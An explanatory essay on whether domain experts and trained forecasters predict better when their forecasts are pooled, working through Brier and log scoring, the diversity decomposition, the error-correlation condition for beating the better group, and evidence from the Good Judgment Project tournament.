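# Do domain experts and trained forecasters predict better together than apart?

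## Who the two groups are and what "beating" them means

In judgmental forecasting, people rather than statistical models estimate how likely a future event is. Governments, companies and charitable funders use it when they have little data, for example to predict whether a war will spread, when a regulator will approve a new vaccine, or how fast a technology will improve. Two kinds of people make these forecasts. Domain experts know the subject, as a virologist knows vaccines. Trained forecasters have a record of accurate, scored forecasts across many subjects, but may have no background in the one at hand.

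A ministry that needs a forecast can pay for specialists, trained forecasters, or both. RAND, the American policy research organisation, offers clients a similar choice between a commercial forecasting platform, a curated panel of subject-matter experts, and a combination of the two. Accuracy justifies paying for both only if the combination forecasts better than the better group would alone.

*Can policymakers trust forecasters*, a review of the evidence by the Washington think tank IFP, found that the best forecasters seemed only slightly ahead of domain experts. The reviewers came away less confident in the usual argument for trained forecasters, which is that they beat specialists in the specialists' own fields. A narrow gap makes combining the two groups more interesting, because a group that was far behind would mostly make the average prediction worse.

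### Two ways of choosing people

In the summer of 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu collected forecasts from 10 domain experts and 11 trained forecasters for *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*. The experts needed training in a field such as virology or infectious disease, several years of relevant research, and up-to-date knowledge of COVID-19 vaccine work, but no experience of stating probabilities. The trained forecasters could qualify without knowing any biology if they ranked in the top 1% of roughly 15,000 people on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and had forecast there consistently for at least a year.

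Credentials screen for knowledge but not for the ability to turn it into a sensible numerical forecast. A track record screens for that ability, but only on past questions, which may not resemble the new one. It also takes time to build, whereas anyone can check a virologist's credentials before asking the first question. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) describe finding an elite group as taking thousands of forecasters, hundreds of questions and several years. With fewer questions, organisers identify top performers less reliably. The best-known elite group is the superforecasters, whom *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes as the top 2% of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011.

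Some papers use "expert" for domain experts, and others use it for trained forecasters. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses it for people in relevant occupations, such as epidemiologists and statisticians. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the "expert forecasters" are ten people whom Metaculus hired because they had forecast well before. They are trained forecasters, so their scores don't show how well domain experts predict.

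Some people belong to both groups. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a December 2024 interview, features Lennart Heim, who researched the computing power behind advanced AI and also held "Pro Forecaster" status for his accuracy on RAND's public platform. He counts as both a domain expert and a trained forecaster on a question about demand for AI chips, but only as a trained forecaster on the war in Ukraine, which he also forecast. Membership therefore depends on the question as well as the person, and a study comparing the groups has to decide where to put people like him.

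### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the difference is 0.3 and the score is 0.09.

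This Brier score has two versions. Brier's own formula adds up the squared distances for every possible outcome, so the 30% on "no rain" contributes another 0.09 and the total is 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 2. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, people now commonly use the name for half that total, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.5 on the longer one, so a 0.3 reported without its scale could be either worse than guessing or clearly better. In March 2026 the operators of ForecastBench, a running test of AI models against human forecasters, adopted a third scale, the "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that coin-flip guessing earns 50% on this index and perfect foresight 100%, and that all rankings stay the same.

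The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It penalizes extreme confidence in the wrong outcome much more heavily than the Brier score does. If one person gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened, their Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998 on the shorter scale. Their log scores, in natural logarithms, would be −4.6 and −6.9, and someone who gave the event no chance would score minus infinity. For dates and quantities, where people draw a probability curve, the log score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value and can be positive. McAndrew and his co-authors scored their vaccine forecasts this way.

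Both scores are strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines this to mean that a forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* gets the best expected score only by stating *p*. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 100% worsens it to 0.30.

Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecaster had said rain was more likely, but even when the stated chance was 80% or higher, it rained no more than half the time.

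But good calibration alone does not make a good forecaster. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A person who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. That person would have scored 0.42 on the 0 to 2 scale, while the actual forecaster, who varied the probabilities, scored 0.19.

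### Making one forecast out of many

An aggregate is a single forecast computed from several. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle probability when they are sorted. If five people say 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 60%, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%. A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, whether it is careless or well informed.

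A linear pool is a weighted average of people's probabilities, or of their whole probability distributions. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace the idea to the statistician Stone in 1961. With equal weights, it is the mean. Pooling distributions this way keeps disagreement visible. If half a panel expects a vaccine in the spring and the other half expects it in the autumn, the pooled curve has two humps rather than one peak in the summer, when nobody expected it.

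Equal weighting in a mixed pool of domain experts and trained forecasters can mean equal weight for each person or for each group. The vaccine study weighted each person equally. On average, 6 experts and 8 trained forecasters took part in each of its surveys, so the experts held about 43% of the weight on a question that everyone answered. Averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results would have given the experts half. The choice matters little when the groups are nearly equal in size, but with 10 experts and 200 forecasters, weighting each person equally would give the experts only about 5% of the weight.

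### Three meanings of "beats"

Suppose the experts' aggregate probability for an event is 60%, the forecasters' is 90%, and the event happens. The equally weighted average of the two is 75%.

| | Probability | Brier score (0 to 1) | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.51 |
| Trained forecasters | 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Average of the two groups' scores | | 0.085 | 0.17 | −0.31 |
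| Mixed pool | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | −0.29 |

The pool does better than the average of the two groups' scores and worse than the trained forecasters. The first result would hold for any two different forecasts, because on the 0 to 1 scale the Brier score of an equally weighted pool is always the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. Here the gap is 0.3, a quarter of its square is 0.0225, and 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. Had the event not happened, the two groups would have scored 0.36 and 0.81, for an average of 0.585, and the pool would have scored 0.5625, which is again 0.0225 lower.

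This makes it easy to claim success for a pool, because "the pool beat them" can mean any of three things.

"Beating" the two groups can mean that the pool beat a typical individual. In the vaccine study, the consensus of both groups consistently ranked above the 50th percentile of individual forecasts, but a pool of only experts or only forecasters might have ranked just as high.

"Beating" the two groups can mean that the pool beat their average score. The formula guarantees this under the Brier score whenever the groups disagree, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Pooling can still help a ministry that cannot tell in advance which group will do better, because it avoids relying on the worse one alone.

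Beating them can also mean that the pooled forecast beat the better group's own aggregate. Only this would show that the two groups predict better together than apart. An average of the two groups' forecasts can't do this on a single yes-or-no question, because the truth is 0 or 1 and the average lies between the two forecasts. It can do so over many questions if each group is closer on some of them and neither is too far behind overall. This standard is demanding because a researcher identifies the better group after the answers are known, while a ministry has to choose beforehand.

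### Fair comparisons

A pooled forecast should be compared with another pooled forecast. Averaging removes some individual error whoever the individuals are, so a pool that outscores single experts may owe its lead to the averaging. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review by technicalities (a forum username), Yagudin and Arb (2022) from a small research consultancy, describes the ideal test as a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts. The reviewers found that several studies had too few experts to produce a good aggregate, or had experts with goals other than accuracy.

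The comparison can also depend on how a study summarises its scores. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.0225 for its ten trained forecasters, their median over 157 questions, which is far better than the 0.1352 it reports for o3, an OpenAI model. The forecasters' mean score is 0.1573, pulled up by a minority of bad misses. Brier scores are usually reported as means, and if o3's figure is a mean, o3 scored better than the forecasters on that measure.

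The pools being compared should also be the same size. Suppose that each person's forecast carries an independent random error of about 20 percentage points. The mean of 10 such forecasts is typically off by about 6 points, and the mean of 20 by about 4.5. Adding ten experts to ten forecasters would therefore improve the result even if the experts predicted no differently from the forecasters. A pool of five experts and five forecasters should instead be compared with a pool of ten from the better group. Averaging more forecasts does not reduce errors that everyone shares. Size matters most when panels are small, and in over half of the 53 articles that McAndrew and Wattanachit's team reviewed, researchers combined the forecasts of fewer than ten experts.

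Pooling independent forecasts is different from letting the groups inform each other. A cross-informed forecast is one that a person makes after seeing the other group's forecasts, reasons or models. The vaccine study contains both kinds. For the first days of each survey, participants forecast without seeing anyone else's answers. The platform then showed them the consensus of both groups, and they could revise. Once experts have moved towards the forecasters' number, their forecasts no longer show how well experts predict alone, and any gain from pooling may come from the exchange rather than the averaging. Institutions often want the exchange. Metaculus describes a project with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which agency staff provided expert input and hired forecasters updated their predictions of respiratory disease throughout the season.

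### Four positions

Supporters of the mixed pool think the two groups know different things and make different mistakes, so their average can be more accurate than either group alone. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in a comment on the 2022 review for forecasters "and" experts rather than one "versus" the other. Those who would rely on trained forecasters reply that skill with probabilities carries over from subject to subject, and that specialists who lack it make the combined forecast worse. Those who would rely on domain experts think outsiders cannot tell which evidence matters in technical fields, a view to which the 2022 reviewers gave some credence for machine learning, at 40% confidence. Others think averaging improves accuracy more than the choice of people does. McAndrew and Wattanachit's team lend this view some support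 by observing that large crowds of novices, simply averaged, rival combinations of experts.

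## The case for a mixed pool: how averaging two groups can beat the better one

Supporters of the mixed pool argue that the two groups know different things and so make different mistakes. A virologist knows how a vaccine works, which trial sites are struggling to recruit volunteers, and what colleagues think of unpublished results. A trained forecaster knows how often earlier vaccines got through their trials, how often official timetables slip, and how to turn an impression into a probability without being overconfident or too cautious. The virologist may trust a promising mechanism too much, while the forecaster may be misled by a historical record of vaccines unlike this one. Averaging their predictions should cancel some of these mistakes.

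Several writers make parts of this argument. Atanasov (2023) treats expertise and forecasting skill as conceptually and empirically distinct. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, argues that differences in how a group's members predict matter as much to the group's prediction as their accuracy, though he was writing about company workforces rather than forecasting panels. McAndrew and colleagues describe expert panels and large crowds as two ways to get more varied predictions, and they list correlation between experts as an open problem in the field.

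### Average error minus spread

The mathematics behind Page's claim is short. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked it out for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numerical predictions. Call the outcome *y*, one person's forecast *f*ᵢ, and the mean of everyone's forecasts *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts, the error of the mean and that person's distance from the mean:

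*y* − *f*ᵢ = (*y* − *m*) − (*f*ᵢ − *m*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*y* − *f*ᵢ)² = (*y* − *m*)² + (*f*ᵢ − *m*)² − 2(*y* − *m*)(*f*ᵢ − *m*)

Now average this over everyone. The last term disappears, because people's distances above the mean exactly offset other people's distances below it. Rearranging what remains gives the diversity decomposition:

**squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread**

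The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for a weighted average, where the weights must add up to one and apply to both the errors and the spread.

Suppose three people expect a regulator to approve a vaccine in 8, 11 and 20 months, and approval takes 12. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. Their mean forecast is 13 months, and their squared distances from it are 25, 4 and 49, which average 26. Subtracting this spread from the average squared error gives 27 − 26 = 1, which is the squared error of the mean, since it missed by one month. With two forecasts, each is half the gap between them away from the mean, so the spread is a quarter of the squared gap. The Brier scores for the groups at 60% and 90% follow the same rule.

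*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the decomposition to probabilities on yes-or-no questions. It also notes that Wood and colleagues extended the result in 2023 to a family of scores that includes the log score.

An organisation can calculate the spread before the event because it does not depend on the outcome. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the average squared error also cannot be lower than the spread. If the experts say 20% and the forecasters say 60%, the spread is 0.04, so the average of the two groups' Brier scores will be at least 0.04 whatever happens. Agreement does not set a comparable maximum, because two groups that both say 20% may both be badly wrong.

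Since the spread is never negative, this guarantees that the mean does no worse than the average member, but not that it beats the best one. In the example, the mean and the person who said 11 both missed by one month. If the third person had said 26 months instead of 20, the spread would have risen from 26 to 62, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 27 to 71, and the mean would have missed by three months.

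This limits Page's claim that difference matters as much as accuracy. The two terms count equally in the decomposition, but an organiser can seldom change one without changing the other. Inviting someone with an eccentric view increases the spread and usually the average error too. Krogh and Vedelsby found the same trade-off when they trained five networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples. They withheld a different set of 40 examples from each network, hoping that the networks' outputs would differ more and that this would outweigh the loss of individual accuracy. The ensemble did no better than when every network was trained on all 200, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

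### Does diversity beat ability?

Page also makes a stronger claim, that a diverse team can beat a team of the best individuals. This claim comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and concerns searching for a solution rather than averaging estimates.

Their problem solvers are small algorithms that look for the highest value in a ring of 2,000 numbers. Each algorithm has three step sizes between 1 and 20. From its starting point it looks ahead by its first step, moves there if the value is higher, then tries its next step, and continues until none of the three steps reaches a higher value. Ten algorithms picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better together than the ten that had done best alone. Page attributes this to the best performers searching in similar ways and so getting stuck in the same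 places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, for which Page lists four conditions. The problem must be hard enough that nobody always solves it alone. Everyone must have some relevant competence. For any answer short of the best, somebody must be able to improve on it. The teams must be fairly large and come from a much larger pool of candidates.

Thompson (2014), a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that these assumptions already contain the conclusion. They imply that all the algorithms together always find the best answer, that the best algorithm alone sometimes fails, and that several copies of one algorithm do no better than one copy. The proof relies on such copies. With six kinds of algorithm, a random team of fifty almost certainly includes every kind, while the "best" fifty out of 10,000 random draws are almost certainly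 all copies of the top one. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on whom an employer should hire.

Thompson reproduced the simulation too, but disputed that diversity caused the random team's success. If it did, a team chosen for maximum diversity should do even better, but every such team Thompson tried did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Page had already written in 2007 that the result holds only under certain conditions. This caveat corrects anyone who applies the result everywhere, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the conditions assume what the theorem claims to prove. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show whether or when it does.

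The best reply for supporters of a mixed pool is that they do not need Hong and Page's theorem. It concerns search teams, which can keep the best answer any member finds and discard the others, whereas an average includes every forecast, good or bad. Thompson's critique of the theorem therefore does not affect the diversity decomposition. Even if the theorem were sound, it would not show that an average of two groups beats the better one. That depends on how large the groups' errors are and how far they coincide.

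### Bracketing

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose a hospital will admit 100 patients next week. If one person says 90 and another says 120, they miss by 10 and 20, but their average of 105 misses by only 5. If they say 110 and 120, they again miss by 10 and 20, but their average of 115 misses by 15. Without bracketing, the absolute error of the average estimate equals the average of the two absolute errors. Its squared error is slightly lower than the average of the two squared errors, at 225 compared with 250 in this example.

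The average of two estimates can beat the better one on a single question only if they bracket the truth, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. Even then, it doesn't always. If the better estimate misses by *a* and the worse one misses by *b* in the other direction, their average misses by (*b* − *a*)/2, which is smaller than *a* only if *b* is less than three times *a*. If the true value is 100, for example, averaging an estimate of 90 with one of 120 gives 105, which is closer than 90, but averaging it with 140 gives 115, which is further away.

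Larrick and Soll found that people often believe an average of two judges' estimates will be no more accurate than the typical judge. This mistake became less common when the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, and when the experimenters made this easier to see. People who make the mistake have little reason to pool estimates and will tend to look for the one best adviser instead.

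With yes-or-no questions, a pool can beat both groups only across several questions, because two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Suppose two events both happen. The experts gave the first a 90% chance and the second 60%, and the forecasters gave the first 60% and the second 90%. Each group has a mean Brier score of 0.085 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. The average forecast is 75% for both events and scores 0.0625.

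### How much worse the second group can be

The general condition for two groups follows from Bates and Granger's 1969 work. In *Combining forecasts*, a review of the field, Clemen (1989) credits them and Reid, who published at about the same time, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

The condition depends on two quantities, *r* and *c*. A group's root-mean-square error is the square root of its average squared error, which for probabilities is the mean Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale. Let *r* be the worse group's root-mean-square error divided by the better group's. Let *c* be the error correlation, the average product of the two groups' errors divided by the product of their root-mean-square errors. It equals 1 when the errors are always proportional with the same sign, 0 when their products average to zero, and −1 when the errors are always proportional with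 opposite signs.

The pool's error on any question is half the sum of the two groups' errors. If the better group's average squared error is 1, the worse group's is *r*², and squaring and averaging gives

pool's average squared error = (1 + *r*² + 2*cr*) / 4

The pool beats the better group when this is less than 1, or equivalently when *r*² + 2*cr* is less than 3. In the example with the two events, *r* is 1 and *c* is 0.04/0.085, or 0.47. The pool's error is then 0.735 times either group's, which is 0.735 × 0.085 = 0.0625, as before.

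| Worse group's error relative to better group's (*r*) | Ratio of mean Brier scores (*r*²) | With equal weights, *c* must be below | With ideal weights, *c* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1.73 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

When the two groups are almost equally accurate, as IFP's review suggests they are, an equal-weight pool beats the better group unless their errors are nearly identical. As the accuracy gap grows, the errors must be much less correlated for the pool to win. Once the worse group's Brier score is three times the better group's, the pool wins only if the groups tend to err in opposite directions.

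The last column shows the result when the organiser can give the better group more weight. If that group starts with all the weight, moving a small share *w* to the other changes the average squared error by about −2*w*(1 − *cr*), so the error falls if *c* is below 1/*r*. Above that limit, the worse group's best weight is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise noticed that a network could be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that it was best to ignore it.

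Ideal weights let some pools beat the better group when equal weights would not, but the gain may be small. If *r* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5, an equal-weight pool has an average squared error 19% higher than the better group's. The ideal pool gives the worse group 14% of the weight and has an error about 4% lower than the better group's. The organiser would have to estimate *r* and *c* to find that weight, usually from a short record of past questions, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that weights calculated this way perform poorly in practice.

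On yes-or-no questions, *c* can look discouragingly high because the same unforeseeable luck enters both groups' errors. Suppose that events of some kind have a 20% chance of happening and that no available information could improve on this estimate. Someone who always said 20% would average a Brier score of 0.16. If the experts typically stray from 20% by 10 points and the forecasters by 12, independently of each other, they score about 0.170 and 0.174. The correlation between their errors is 0.93, even though their misjudgments are unrelated.

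The condition works as long as *r* and *c* come from the same set of errors. Luck also makes the groups' scores more alike, so *r* measured on the Brier scores is 1.01. The limit for *c* is then 0.97, which is above the measured 0.93, and the pool does win, with a score of 0.166. A reader who knew that the forecasters strayed 1.2 times as far might instead compare 0.93 with the limit of 0.65 and wrongly reject the pool. The example also shows that a real gain can look small on the Brier scale when most of the score is luck.

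A bias that both groups share counts as correlation. Yaniv (2011) describes a person's estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias. Suppose experts and forecasters both predict a vaccine's approval date 10 weeks too early on average, with independent random errors of about 10 weeks. Each group's root-mean-square error is 14.1 weeks, *c* is 0.5, and the pool's error is 12.2 weeks. If the forecasters were instead 10 weeks too late on average, *c* would be −0.5 and the pool's error would be 7.1 weeks.

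The usual correlation coefficient would not show this difference. It is calculated after subtracting each group's average error, so it would be zero in both cases. A study that reported only this coefficient could make two groups look independent when both were too optimistic about every date.

### Mixing or numbers?

To separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of a larger panel, suppose that everyone is equally accurate and nobody is biased. Suppose also, for illustration, that two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6 if they are in the same group and 0.4 if they are in different groups.

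The error variance of an average is the mean error covariance over all ordered pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves. Twenty people make 400 such pairs. If all twenty are experts, the 20 self-pairs have a covariance of 1 and the other 380 pairs have a covariance of 0.6, so the mean is 0.62. With ten people from each group, the covariance is 1 for the 20 self-pairs, 0.6 for the 180 other pairs within a group, and 0.4 for the 200 pairs across groups, so the mean is 0.52.

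| Panel | Share of one person's error variance that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 from one group | 0.64 |
| 20 from one group | 0.62 |
| 5 from each group | 0.54 |
| 10 from each group | 0.52 |
| Unlimited number from one group | 0.60 |
| Unlimited number, half from each group | 0.50 |

A study that compared ten experts with a mixed panel of twenty would find that squared error dropped from 0.64 to 0.52. Only 0.02 of that drop comes from having more people, and the other 0.10 from mixing the groups. The mixed panel's typical error is about 8% smaller than that of twenty people from one group.

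With these correlations, two experts and two forecasters would leave 0.60 of the variance, as much as an unlimited number of experts would. A formula that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985 helps explain why, by converting a panel of people with correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, twenty people are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. An eleventh expert with the same training and data as the first ten adds very little, even though people making forecasts are not exact copies of one another. Thompson called it artificial to assume that copies of a problem solver add nothing, since ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

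If everyone is equally accurate, the advantage of a half-and-half panel over a single-group panel of the same size is half the difference between the within-group and between-group error correlations. Here it is half of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.10, regardless of panel size. If errors correlate as strongly between the groups as within them, mixing gains nothing, and if they correlate more strongly between groups, mixing makes the panel less accurate.

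Averaging within each group also makes the two groups' errors more correlated, because it removes individual slips and leaves the errors that members share. Two individuals from different groups have an error correlation of 0.4, but for the averages of ten experts and ten forecasters it is 0.625, and for very large groups it approaches 0.67. At 0.67, combining the groups beats the better one only if the worse group's root-mean-square error is at most about 19% larger. Someone who used the correlation between individuals instead would conclude that a much less accurate group could still help.

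### Why experts make the same mistakes

Whether mixing helps therefore depends on why people in one group make similar errors, and whether the same causes affect the other group. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) cite earlier studies which found that experts' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60.

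In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's answer is a weighted average of several cues, such as medical test results or economic indicators, plus random noise. Two experts may agree because they weight the cues similarly. They may also agree because the cues rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one an expert relies on.

Correlation between cues was the stronger influence over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu examined, and increasingly so as the number of cues grew. They also simulated four sets of 1,000 experts who all saw the same eight moderately correlated cues. Each set had its own pattern of weights, but these differences had little effect on how much the experts agreed.

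They then tried the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated players' value from four or five statistics without seeing the players' names. The average correlation between experts ranged from 0.88 in the group given the most strongly correlated statistics to 0.61 in the group given the least correlated ones. The model predicted 0.92 and 0.60, and it also predicted the correct order of the two middle groups. This is a modest test, with only about four people in each group.

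These figures measure agreement between judgments, not between errors, so they can't be used directly in the two-group condition. Two perfect experts would agree completely and make no errors. Broomell and Budescu account for this by calculating the minimum agreement two experts can have at a given level of accuracy. In the cases they plotted, the experts' agreement was at least halfway from that minimum to perfect agreement. The baseball experts' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' true value. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the correlation between experts' estimates at a little over 0.5 after removing the part due to the true value. So accuracy explains some of their agreement, but much of the rest looks like shared error.

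In the model, having different evidence makes people more independent than weighing the same evidence differently, which has little effect. The results therefore support the case for a mixed pool more when experts and forecasters know different things than when they only think differently. Supporters often emphasize the difference in thinking, saying that experts give more weight to mechanisms and forecasters to base rates. A mixed panel has better prospects if the virologists know about unpublished trial results and the forecasters have compiled past approval times that the virologists have never looked up.

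Low correlation is not always a good sign, because random noise also lowers it. Forecasters who were guessing would look usefully independent of the experts, and only their poor accuracy, which raises *r*, would show that they were guessing. Page guards against the same problem by requiring that everyone have some relevant competence. He doubts that anthropologists and economists working in a physics laboratory would produce cold fusion, however differently they approached it.

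Trained forecasters may also share more evidence with the experts than the argument assumes. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1986 comment by Morris, who attributed overlap between experts to common data, similar training and public discussion of each other's views. Trained forecasters usually lack the experts' training, but they can follow the same data and discussion, and on a technical question they may have little else to go on. If most of what they know comes from the experts' own papers and interviews, they will repeat many of the experts' mistakes, and adding ten forecasters to a panel of experts will improve it little more than adding ten more experts would.

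## The case for relying on trained forecasters: geopolitical tournaments

If experts and trained forecasters share most of their evidence, mixing them gains little. Those who would rely on trained forecasters alone argue that mixing also makes the forecast worse. In their view, if forecasting skill carries over between subjects and organisers can measure it, they should fill the panel with the most skilled forecasters. Domain experts are not selected for this skill, so they will usually be less accurate and will make the combined forecast less accurate too. In terms of the two-group condition, those who hold this view claim that *r*, the experts' error relative to the forecasters', is too large for any difference between the groups' mistakes to make up for it.

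### Tetlock's political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the probabilities of political events. According to IFP's review, regional specialists predicted events in their own region little better than random guessing, and no better than a group Tetlock called "dilettantes". Simple statistical models predicted better than the people did. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) mentions similar results from other fields, where simple models often beat intuition at tasks such as graduate admissions and predicting parole violations.

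The dilettantes in Tetlock's book were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their precise area, which he explains only in the last appendix. People often take them for well-informed amateurs and conclude that amateurs can match specialists, but undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

Specialists in one area could predict events in another about as well as that area's own specialists, so detailed local knowledge added little to a general professional background. People without such a background predicted much worse. The book predates any known group of skilled amateur forecasters, so the reviewers did not count it as evidence on whether such people beat experts.

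If regional expertise does not identify the accurate people, an organiser has to choose by something else, which indirectly helps the case for trained forecasters. One candidate was thinking style, because Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many theories and sources, consistently beat "hedgehogs", who relied on a single theory. Past accuracy is a more direct guide, but someone has to measure it first.

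### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for that kind of measurement. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions that the intelligence agencies chose. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives examples such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

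One of the teams was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and, before starting, spent about two hours on psychological and political knowledge tests and about an hour on training. Those who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate worth $150 or $250.

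The project scored each forecast every day that a question was open and averaged the daily Brier scores, using the scale from 0 to 2. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. Someone who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest scores 0.32 a day and then 0.02 a day, for an average of 0.17. Averaging the daily scores rewards people for reaching the right answer early.

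The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* reports that the project's best algorithms were on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the project's successor company, Good Judgment, say that the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the four other teams. These figures measure the whole method, including training, teamwork, choice of forecasters and statistics, so we can't tell from them how much the choice of forecasters contributed.

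Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute the project's success to training, teamwork and an algorithm that identified the best forecasters and gave them more weight. The training taught volunteers to resist common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. Domain experts can take the same training and work in the same kind of team, so the argument for using trained forecasters alone depends on selecting the best forecasters.

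At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each part of the tournament to become superforecasters. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters*, reports that for two years running they did not slip back towards the average, as most would have if they had merely been lucky. This held across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

### What selection added

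Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, measured how this selection affected the crowd's combined forecast. In the fourth season, the project ran two systems, each with a crowd of superforecasters and a much larger crowd of ordinary volunteers. One was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of $60 for a contract that pays $100 implies a 60% chance. The other was a team poll. People discussed each question with teammates and gave their own probabilities, and an algorithm combined them.

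| System | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

These are mean Brier scores over 136 questions, on the 0 to 2 scale. Across both systems, the superforecasters' scores were about 21% lower than the ordinary volunteers', a highly statistically significant difference. Markets and polls did not differ significantly. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' polls scored 15% better than the ordinary volunteers' polls did after the full statistical treatment. Atanasov concludes more generally that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how an organiser collects or combines their forecasts.

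These scores show how adding weaker forecasters could reduce accuracy. The ordinary poll's score was 1.30 times the elite poll's, so *r* is 1.14. An equal-weight average of the two polls would beat the elite poll only if their error correlation, *c*, was below 0.74. Both crowds could read the same news and met the same surprises, so the correlation could easily have been higher. Weighting each person equally would have been worse still, because superforecasters were only 24% of the 569 people in the polls.

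But the ordinary volunteers weren't a panel of domain experts, and about 62% of them joined in the fourth season, while every superforecaster had competed before. Part of the 21% advantage may therefore come from practice, or from the commitment of people who return year after year. Mellers called superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". To the extent that the project created them, experts with the same training, teammates and practice might catch up. The 2022 reviewers gave a 33% chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters.

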